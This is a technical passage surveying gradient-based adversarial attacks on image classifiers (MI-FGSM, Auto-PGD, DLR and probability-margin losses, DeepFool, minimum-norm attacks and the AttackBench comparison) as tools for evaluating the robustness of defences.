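1. Start at the original image, set the running sum $g^{(0)}$ to zero and set the step size to α = ε/T.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, divide it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and add it to the decayed running sum:
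$$g^{(t+1)} = \mu \, g^{(t)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y) \rVert_1}.$$
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the sum:
$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(g^{(t+1)}\right).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $T$ steps are done.

Step 2 normalises the gradient because gradients vary a lot in size between iterations, and a single large one would otherwise dominate the sum. Setting μ = 0 gives ordinary iterative FGSM. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, which makes $g$ the plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

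Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −2 over four steps, in some small unit. Iterative FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down by equal amounts, so it ends where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the running sums are 3, 2, 4 and 2, so the value moves up four times. Momentum helps if the negative gradients came from small bumps in the loss surface. If the best direction had changed, momentum would keep moving the value the wrong way for a few more steps.

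A step size of ε/T keeps the image within the budget without projection, but it is the smallest step size that can reach the limit. An evaluator with white-box access should use larger steps and project after each one.

Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM largely for transfer, where an image built to fool one network also fools another that the attacker can't inspect. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 levels and 10 steps. Images built against an undefended network, Inception v3, fooled another undefended network, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time with iterative FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. Momentum also roughly doubled the success rate in most of their other pairings. The original paper and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) both attribute the better transfer to momentum steadying the direction of the steps.

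Momentum made almost no difference on the networks whose gradients the attack used. With or without it, the attack fooled each of the four at least 98.5% of the time. Those networks had no defence, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement.

Croce and Hein give a better test because they ran PGD with and without momentum on defended models, using 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy and a step size of ε/4, momentum changed measured robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on 22 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at ε = 8/255. On seven of nine MNIST models, it lowered robust accuracy by between 0.25 and 1.2 points. Momentum can also weaken the attack. With steps of 2ε, Wang and Zhang's model had a robust accuracy of 61.03% under plain PGD and 67.71% under PGD with momentum. Momentum probably interferes with the jumps between corners of the allowed set that make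 such large steps useful.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) is Croce and Hein's version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, $N$. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack first computes an ordinary PGD step,

$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\infty\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha^{(k)} \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right),$$

and then combines it with the previous movement:

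$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\infty\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\left(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\right) + 0.25\left(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\right)\right).$$

At each step, APGD moves the image three quarters of the way to the point a plain PGD step would reach, then adds a quarter of the image's previous move. MI-FGSM adds up gradients, whereas APGD reuses the last change to the image. APGD's first step has no previous move to reuse, so it is plain PGD.

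The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. The attack may halve it at each of a series of checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes 22% of the way through the run. Each later gap is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. For $N = 100$, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because the attack is meant to search widely at first and then refine what it finds. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size reaches ε/64 at iteration 93.

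APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that satisfy the 75% rule. If the loss repeatedly rises a little for four steps and then falls back to where it started on the fifth, it rises on 80% of the steps but never exceeds its first peak.

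Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss it has found. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best point found so far.

Because the checkpoints depend on $N$, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. Given more iterations, APGD takes large steps for longer, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. An evaluator checking convergence therefore has to run APGD separately at several lengths. Croce and Hein used 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations.

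Another test compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD matched or beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. On most of the models where it did worse, 2ε was the best fixed step size, which suggests gradient masking. On Wang and Zhang's model, APGD left accuracy at 67.77%, nearly 7 points higher than plain PGD with steps of 2ε did.

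### Cross-entropy, margin and logit-ratio losses

Attacks need a loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer, and cross-entropy is only one choice. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) margin loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

This loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit. Cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates correct from incorrect classifications. For example, a cross-entropy of 1 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.37, which could be the highest among ten classes or could be lower than another class's probability of 0.5.

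Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. It divides the CW loss by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third largest, $z_{(3)}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{CW}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

When the classifier is correct, this loss lies between −1 and 0. It rises as the gap between the correct class's score and the second-highest score shrinks relative to the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

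Adding the same amount to every logit changes none of these losses, but multiplying the logits affects them differently. The table shows a three-class example with a logit of 10 for the correct class and logits of 7 and 4 for the other two.

| Loss | Logits 10, 7, 4 | Logits 100, 70, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.051 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| CW margin | −3 | −30 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten never changes the predicted class, so the scaled classifier has the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy as the original. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can still find far fewer of those examples on the scaled classifier.

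### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Differentiating $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j} p_j \nabla_x z_j = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, so this is the same as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

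Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. As the classifier grows more confident in the right answer, these probabilities approach zero and the gradient shrinks.

In exact arithmetic, a small gradient would not weaken an ℓ∞ attack, because the attack uses only the sign of each entry. But computers usually store these numbers in 32-bit floating point. Once the correct logit leads every other by about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the term in $\nabla_x z_y$ becomes zero. At a lead of around 90 to 100, the remaining probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, the attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

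Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on cross-entropy, using a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD each time, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

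A separate experiment on the full test set attacked the unscaled model, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a targeted form of DLR. PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 78.94% at all three step sizes, with or without momentum. An evaluator might mistake this agreement for convergence, when the attack had barely moved.

The evaluator can easily check for this failure by counting the zero entries in the gradient at the original images. If there are many, the evaluator can attack a copy of the model with its logits divided by a constant. Any adversarial example for the copy also fools the original, unless rounding changes the prediction between two nearly tied classes, which the evaluator can check with one forward pass through the original.

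In principle, an extreme enough scaling factor could also mask the gradient of the CW loss. But the loss worked well on Atzmon and colleagues' model, where APGD with CW left about 40% accuracy, lower than with either form of DLR.

### Comparing the loss with the optimiser

Croce and Hein ran each loss with each version of PGD on the 43 deterministic models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy used momentum and a step size of ε/4. The table compares the average robust accuracy measured with this version and with APGD, using the same number of steps and restarts.

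| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

On these models, the loss mattered more than the optimiser. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Three models account for about three quarters of that difference. Under momentum PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered accuracy from 85.72% to 0.53% on a model by Pang and colleagues, from 78.94% to 40.21% on one by Atzmon and colleagues, and from 20.27% to 0% on an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. On the other 40 models, the switch lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, about the same as the 1.0-point drop from using APGD instead of PGD on cross-entropy. The loss matters most when a defence has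 distorted the gradients, and the evaluator of a new defence doesn't know in advance whether it has.

DLR failed less badly than CW. When each loss was paired with its best attack, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. The largest gap came on Wang and Zhang's model, where accuracy under APGD was 67.77% with cross-entropy, about 64% with CW and 36.58% with DLR. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

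Attacks that use cross-entropy are still worth running. Raising this loss lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class even after the label has changed. This matters for randomised defences, which may label an image just past the decision boundary correctly on the next try. In all nine results that Croce and Hein report on randomised models, APGD gave a lower accuracy with cross-entropy than with DLR.

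### Targeted runs

An untargeted attack pushes the classifier towards any wrong answer. A targeted run picks one wrong class $t$ and raises its logit relative to that of the correct class. Qin and colleagues' long attack did this for each wrong class in turn. The target only guides the search, so any wrong label counts as a success, unlike in the original tests of adversarial logit pairing.

Targeted runs find more errors because the untargeted CW and DLR losses raise whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Suppose a picture of a cat has "dog" as its runner-up. The dog logit rises quickly at first, then stalls just below the cat logit at the edge of the perturbation budget. The deer logit starts much lower but could overtake the cat logit within the same budget. An untargeted attack may keep raising "dog" until it runs out of steps, while a run targeting "deer" works on the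 deer logit from the start. Random restarts often don't solve this, since "dog" may be the runner-up from nearly every starting point.

For targeted use, the DLR loss compares the correct class with the target, and its denominator also takes in the fourth-largest logit, $z_{(4)}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

With the old denominator, the loss would equal −1 whenever the image was correctly classified and $t$ was the third-ranked class, so the gradient would be zero.

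Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs of APGD with the DLR loss against nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The targeted runs reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since an image that survived every run received 900 targeted steps but only 500 untargeted ones. On MNIST, the targeted runs were weaker on six of nine models. The nine targeted runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet.

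Switching an attack from an untargeted to a targeted loss can reverse the ranking of two models. A CIFAR-10 model by Alayrac and colleagues kept 62.03% accuracy under untargeted DLR, compared with 60.64% for Carmon and colleagues' model. Under targeted DLR, their accuracies were 56.27% and 59.54%, respectively.

### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the CW loss is the sum of two parts, $\nabla_x z_{\max}$ for the strongest wrong class and $-\nabla_x z_y$ for the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes models on which one part is so much larger than the other that it sends the attack in the wrong direction.

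Their toy example has a single input at 0 that may move by up to 2 in either direction. The logit of the correct class falls as the input increases, and the logit of the wrong class rises more slowly as the input decreases. The correct-class logit therefore dominates the gradient, and the attack moves the input to +2, where the classifier is still right. An attack that only increased the wrong-class logit would have found the adversarial example near −2.

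Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack splits each run into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it raises only $z_{\max}$ or only $-z_y$, alternating between restarts. For the remaining 80, it raises the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls smoothly to zero. They tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table shows four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, followed by standard adversarial training.

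| Defence | PGD | Untargeted DLR | Margin Decomposition | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.53% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 37.29% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 38.55% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 35.94% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.52% |

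Adversarial interpolation ranked first among 17 defences under PGD but tenth under Margin Decomposition. With targeted DLR, all four imbalanced models fell below standard adversarial training. Those targeted runs took 100 steps per class, so they used more computation than the untargeted ones. Targeting alone was not sufficient, since a targeted attack on the plain margin with small fixed steps still left adversarial interpolation at 66.30%.

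Restarts and momentum did not fix the problem. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps left adversarial interpolation at 70.70% accuracy. MI-FGSM, with 40 steps of 2/255 and two restarts, was slightly weaker than PGD on three of the four models, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Differences that small on 1,000 images don't prove that momentum weakened the attack, but they give no sign that it helped. On the fourth model, bilateral training, momentum lowered accuracy from 60.95% to 51.52%, still 12 points above the accuracy under Margin Decomposition. These models also passed the usual checks for masked gradients. For example, PGD beat FGSM on all of them, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget succeeded on every image.

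Label smoothing is one cause of overestimated robustness. It trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to flatten their gradients. When Ma and colleagues added it to adversarial training of the same architecture, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell from 44.70% to 44.54% under Margin Decomposition. Testing with PGD alone would have shown a false robustness gain of nearly 6 points.

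An evaluator can check for the imbalance by running PGD on $z_{\max}$ alone. This worked better than using the full margin on the four imbalanced models but worse on the model with standard adversarial training, as expected for a loss that omits one of the margin's two terms.

### The probability margin attack

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

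$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y.$$

Writing $p_{\max}$ for the largest wrong-class probability, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla_x \log p_{\max}.$$

The first part is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, and the second pulls towards the leading wrong class. The weights on the two parts change as the attack proceeds.

They ran PGD and APGD for 100 steps with each loss on 29 leading RobustBench models, all more recent than those in Croce and Hein's comparison of losses. The table gives the results for a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and a Swin-L transformer on ImageNet.

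| Model and attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | CW margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% |
| CIFAR-10, APGD | 73.84% | 72.02% | 71.94% | 71.78% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% |
| ImageNet, APGD | 59.25% | 59.69% | 59.63% | 57.85% |

For these two models, switching optimisers changed accuracy by at most about 0.3 points, while switching losses changed it by about 2. Of the older losses, DLR was clearly stronger than cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10 model but slightly weaker on the ImageNet one. The probability margin loss gave the lowest accuracy on all 29 models, by 0.03 to about 1.6 points.

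The full probability margin attack (PMA) uses this loss in Margin Decomposition's two-stage scheme. Used alone, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model and took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues write that it beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but their results show two wins and a tie. PMA combined with targeted APGD reduced accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack did on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time.

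On a defence with very large logits, however, the probability margin should fail as cross-entropy does. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the cross-entropy part of the margin's gradient vanishes, and so does the weight $p_{\max}$ on the other part. PMA is a fast and strong attack on conventional adversarially trained models, but evaluators of an unfamiliar defence should also run a loss based on logits, or scale the logits down first.

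## Searching for the smallest perturbation with DeepFool and later attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, whereas PGD needs a perturbation budget set in advance. DeepFool is the simplest minimum-norm attack, and later ones reuse parts of it. On defended models, however, DeepFool often returns perturbations far larger than the smallest that other attacks find.

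### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear two-class classifier computes $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and predicts one class when $f$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where $f(x) = 0$. A change $r$ alters $f$ by $w^\top r$, so it reaches the boundary when $w^\top r = -f(x)$. In ℓ2, the shortest such change runs along $w$:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

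Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move every input coordinate by the same amount $d$, each in the direction that moves $f$ toward zero. This changes $f$ by $d\,\lVert w \rVert_1$, so the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_1$.

If $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, 0.5)$, then $f(x) = 5$. The ℓ2 norm of $w$ is 5, so the ℓ2 distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is 5/5 = 1. The smallest ℓ2 change is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves $x$ to (0.4, −0.3), where $f = 1.2 - 1.2 = 0$. The ℓ1 norm of $w$ is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both inputs by that amount.

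Both changes push the second input below zero. If the inputs were pixel values between 0 and 1, neither result would be a valid image. Within that range, this classifier would have no adversarial example for $x$, because $f$ cannot be negative when both inputs are zero or more. DeepFool's original formulation has no pixel limits, so an evaluator who uses it must clip each result to the valid range, classify it again and measure the distance after clipping.

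### The DeepFool iteration

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so one linear step usually misses it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore takes repeated steps. Each step computes a linear approximation of the network at the current image and moves the image to the boundary of that approximation. For two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

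With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each rival class. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the network predicts for the original image. Each iteration has four steps:

1. For every other class $k$, compute the logit gap $g_k = z_{\hat{y}} - z_k$ and the gradient difference $w_k = \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_{\hat{y}}$.
2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as $g_k / \lVert w_k \rVert_2$, and pick the class $l$ with the smallest estimate.
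3. Add the change $r = g_l \, w_l / \lVert w_l \rVert_2^2$ to the current image.
4. Stop if the predicted class is no longer $\hat{y}$. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

For ℓ∞, step 2 divides by $\lVert w_k \rVert_1$ instead, and the change in step 3 becomes $g_l \operatorname{sign}(w_l) / \lVert w_l \rVert_1$.

The nearest class may not be the one with the second-largest logit. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 1 higher than for "dog" and 2 higher than for "deer", and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 1 and 4. The estimated distances are then 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "deer", so DeepFool moves the image toward "deer".

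The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, where the label has not yet changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total change by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$. With this overshoot, the change in the linear example becomes (−0.612, −0.816) and $f$ falls to −0.1, so the label flips. The recorded distance rises from 1 to 1.02.

Step 1 needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), users of the CleverHans version can set the number of classes to test and the maximum number of iterations. If the tested classes leave out the nearest one, the attack will move toward a boundary farther away. CIFAR-10 has only nine other classes to test, so there is little reason to leave any out.

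### Why DeepFool overstates the distance

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. It may not have crossed the boundary at the closest point, and it does not search for a closer one.

For a two-input classifier with $f(x) = 1 - 2x_1 - 8x_1x_2$, the gradient at the starting point (0, 0) is (−2, 0), so the second input seems to have no effect. DeepFool moves to (0.5, 0), where $f$ is zero, and the overshoot takes it to (0.51, 0). But the point (0.285, 0.19) is also across the boundary, at a distance of only 0.34, so DeepFool's distance is about 50% too large. Where DeepFool stops, the gradient is (−2, −4.08), so the second input now matters twice as much as the first. An attack that continued from there could use this information.

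Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues said that DeepFool is greedy and might not find the smallest change, but they believed its results were good approximations. They tested it on undefended networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for an older optimisation method. DeepFool took about one second per image, while the older method took over 50. FGSM's average change was 12%, but this comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool used a separate distance for each image.

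They also showed that a poor distance estimate can mislead someone judging a defence. They trained the same network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. The training looked much more beneficial when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool, and the FGSM measurements did not show that robustness had fallen after the first pass. DeepFool can mislead in the same way when a later attack finds much smaller changes.

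### Attacks that keep shrinking the change

Four widely used attacks keep searching for a smaller perturbation after they first cause a misclassification. They differ mainly in how they balance making the perturbation smaller against getting a wrong label.

**Carlini-Wagner ℓ2.** This attack comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and puts both aims into one function. In its untargeted form, it minimises

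$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\right).$$

The second term is zero once the image is misclassified, so the first term then shrinks the change until the image is back at the boundary. If the weight $c$ is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the search tends to end with a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore runs the optimisation several times with a binary search over $c$ and keeps the smallest change that worked. It keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as $(\tanh u + 1)/2$ and optimising $u$.

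**Decoupled direction and norm (DDN)**, published by Rony and colleagues in 2019, is an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use the weight $c$. At each iteration, it takes a gradient step of a set length, then rescales the total change to the current radius. It shrinks the radius by 5% if the image was misclassified and increases it by 5% if not, so fourteen successes in a row are enough to halve it. The radius soon fluctuates around the distance to the boundary while the gradient steps continue to improve the direction.

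Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but keeps pixel values within their allowed range. At each iteration, it projects both the current and original images onto the approximate boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Including the original image pulls the search towards the part of the boundary nearest that image. Whenever the attack finds a misclassified image, it records the distance from the original, moves part of the way back towards the original and continues from there. FAB works in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

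The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, published by Pintor and colleagues in 2021, extends DDN's idea of adjusting the radius to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Until FMN finds a misclassified image, it sets the radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After that, it shrinks the radius below the smallest successful distance so far when the current image is misclassified, and expands it otherwise. The radius adjustments and gradient steps both get smaller during the run, so the radius settles instead of changing by 5% at each step as in DDN.

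Scionis and colleagues recently applied the same rule to Auto-PGD, which gives a distance in one run. Their version starts from a linear estimate of the distance, then shrinks or expands the radius as FMN does and changes the step size in proportion to the radius. When Auto-PGD's checkpoints halve the step size, the attack restarts from the closest adversarial example it has found.

### From distances to accuracy at a chosen budget

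Three details affect the count of images whose distance is greater than ε, and so the measured robust accuracy:

- DeepFool moves away from the *predicted* class, so on an image that the model already gets wrong, it may search for a change that makes the prediction correct. The evaluator should skip the attack on such an image and record a distance of zero.
- An image on which the attack fails has an infinite distance. It counts as robust at every ε, however suspicious the failure is. Leaving it out would change the set of test images.
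- Overshoot can push a distance past the budget. If DeepFool reaches the boundary at 7.9/255, the 2% overshoot makes the distance 8.06/255, so the image counts as robust at 8/255. A binary search along the line between the original and the adversarial image removes most of this error.

Many papers on minimum-norm attacks report only a mean or median distance. Either can rank two defences differently from accuracy at the budget in the claim. Suppose a perfect attack gives these ℓ∞ distances for five images, in pixel levels:

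| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0, 4, 15, 20, 26 | 0, 9, 9, 10, 10 |
| Mean distance | 13 | 7.6 |
| Median distance | 15 | 9 |
| Accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 60% | 80% |

Defence A has the larger mean and median, but Defence B is more accurate at 8/255. Raising A's last distance from 26 to 100 would more than double its mean without changing its accuracy at 8/255. The median gives only the budget at which half of the images are broken. At 12/255, A would have 60% accuracy and B would have none, so the robustness curves cross.

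A mean distance also cannot be converted into accuracy. DeepFool's original results are even harder to compare with a modern benchmark because they average each distance divided by the image's norm. An evaluator should save the distance for every image and compute summaries from those.

### AttackBench

New attacks are usually published with comparisons in which they beat older ones, but these comparisons use different models, amounts of computation and code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attack implementations, counting each norm separately, under the same limit on computation. The implementations covered about 20 attacks and came from six public libraries and the original developers' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. Only 35 of the implementations ran on ImageNet.

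Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes (computing logits) and backward passes (computing gradients). For PGD, this allows about 1,000 steps. A limit on steps alone would be unfair, because some attacks make several passes in each step. Most versions of Carlini-Wagner use 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for different values of $c$, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit the limit. Its results may therefore understate what it can do with more passes.

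Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD needed a search over budgets to find the smallest one that succeeded. The ℓ∞ search started at ε = 1/255, doubled ε after each failure and halved it after each success. Once it had both a failing and a successful budget, it switched to binary search between them. If an attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the search tries 6/255 next. Because PGD had ten budgets to try, each run had only about 100 steps.

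**The optimality index.** For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances give the lowest available robustness curve, which reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_0$. Let $A_\star$ be the area under this curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A$ the area under the curve of the attack being scored. With clean accuracy $\rho(0)$, the attack's optimality on that model is

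$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_\star}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the smallest known distance on every image scores 1. An attack's global optimality is its average score over models.

The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, with every distance above $\varepsilon_0$ reduced to $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the smallest known distances for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels, which have a mean of 5.6. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 12 and clean accuracy is 80%, the area for a useless attack is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Another attack finds distances of 0, 3, 5, 12 and 20. Reducing the 20 to 12 gives a mean of 6.4, so the attack's optimality is (9.6 − 6.4) / (9.6 − 5.6), or 80%.

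The index therefore has the same limitation as a mean distance. An attack with a high score can still be weak at the one budget a defence was built for. In the example, both sets of distances give 40% accuracy at 8 levels, though one attack scores 100% and the other 80%. The index also depends on which attacks are tested, so a score of 100% does not prove that an attack found the true minimum. A better attack could lower $A_\star$ and reduce the scores of all the others.

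On CIFAR-10, σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack designed for ℓ0, had the best average score in that norm, at 98.4%. PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, led in ℓ1 with 93.2%. DDN and Auto-PGD tied for the lead in ℓ2 with 92.9%, and targeted Auto-PGD led in ℓ∞ with 97.6%. DeepFool was among the five lowest entries in both norms where it ran. Its Foolbox version scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞.

The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives ℓ2 optimality on the five CIFAR-10 models from the extended version of the paper. The model with obfuscated gradients uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, which makes its gradients unreliable.

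| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Trained for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% |
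| Auto-PGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% |

On the model with obfuscated gradients, DeepFool eventually fooled the classifier on every image, but almost always with changes far larger than necessary. FAB failed in the same way, although it was close to the best attack on three other models. Both attacks decide how far to move by dividing a logit gap by the size of the gradient, so they probably move the wrong distance when that size is meaningless. DDN, FMN and Auto-PGD control their step length separately from the gradient's size. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or use a similar technique, and that none of the winners has a fixed step size.

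In ℓ∞, even FGSM averaged 62.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than DeepFool. DeepFool did better on the undefended model, but FGSM did better on all four defended ones. Unlike in the 2015 comparison, FGSM could use a different ε for each image.

Some of the per-model scores are inconsistent with the definition of the index. One version of Auto-PGD ran one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended model, and its only counted successes were the 5.2% of images that the model already got wrong. It should score zero, but the extended paper lists it at 66.2% in ℓ2. Scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable. This unreliability does not explain DeepFool's poor results, since the Foolbox version succeeded on more than 90% of images on every CIFAR-10 model.

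### Faults in attack libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different distances. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets. ART's version might do much better without the limit, but an evaluator comparing attacks with the same number of passes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Auto-PGD.

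On ImageNet, the original code did worse than the version in Adversarial Library, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while the other version used DLR. They do not report a test that changed only the loss, so other differences in the code may have contributed to the gap.

Other faults waste computation or stop the attack altogether:

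- Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks can crash on a batch because of an invalid class index.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash in ℓ0 during the projection.
- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from misclassified images, crashes if it cannot find a misclassified starting point for every image in the batch.

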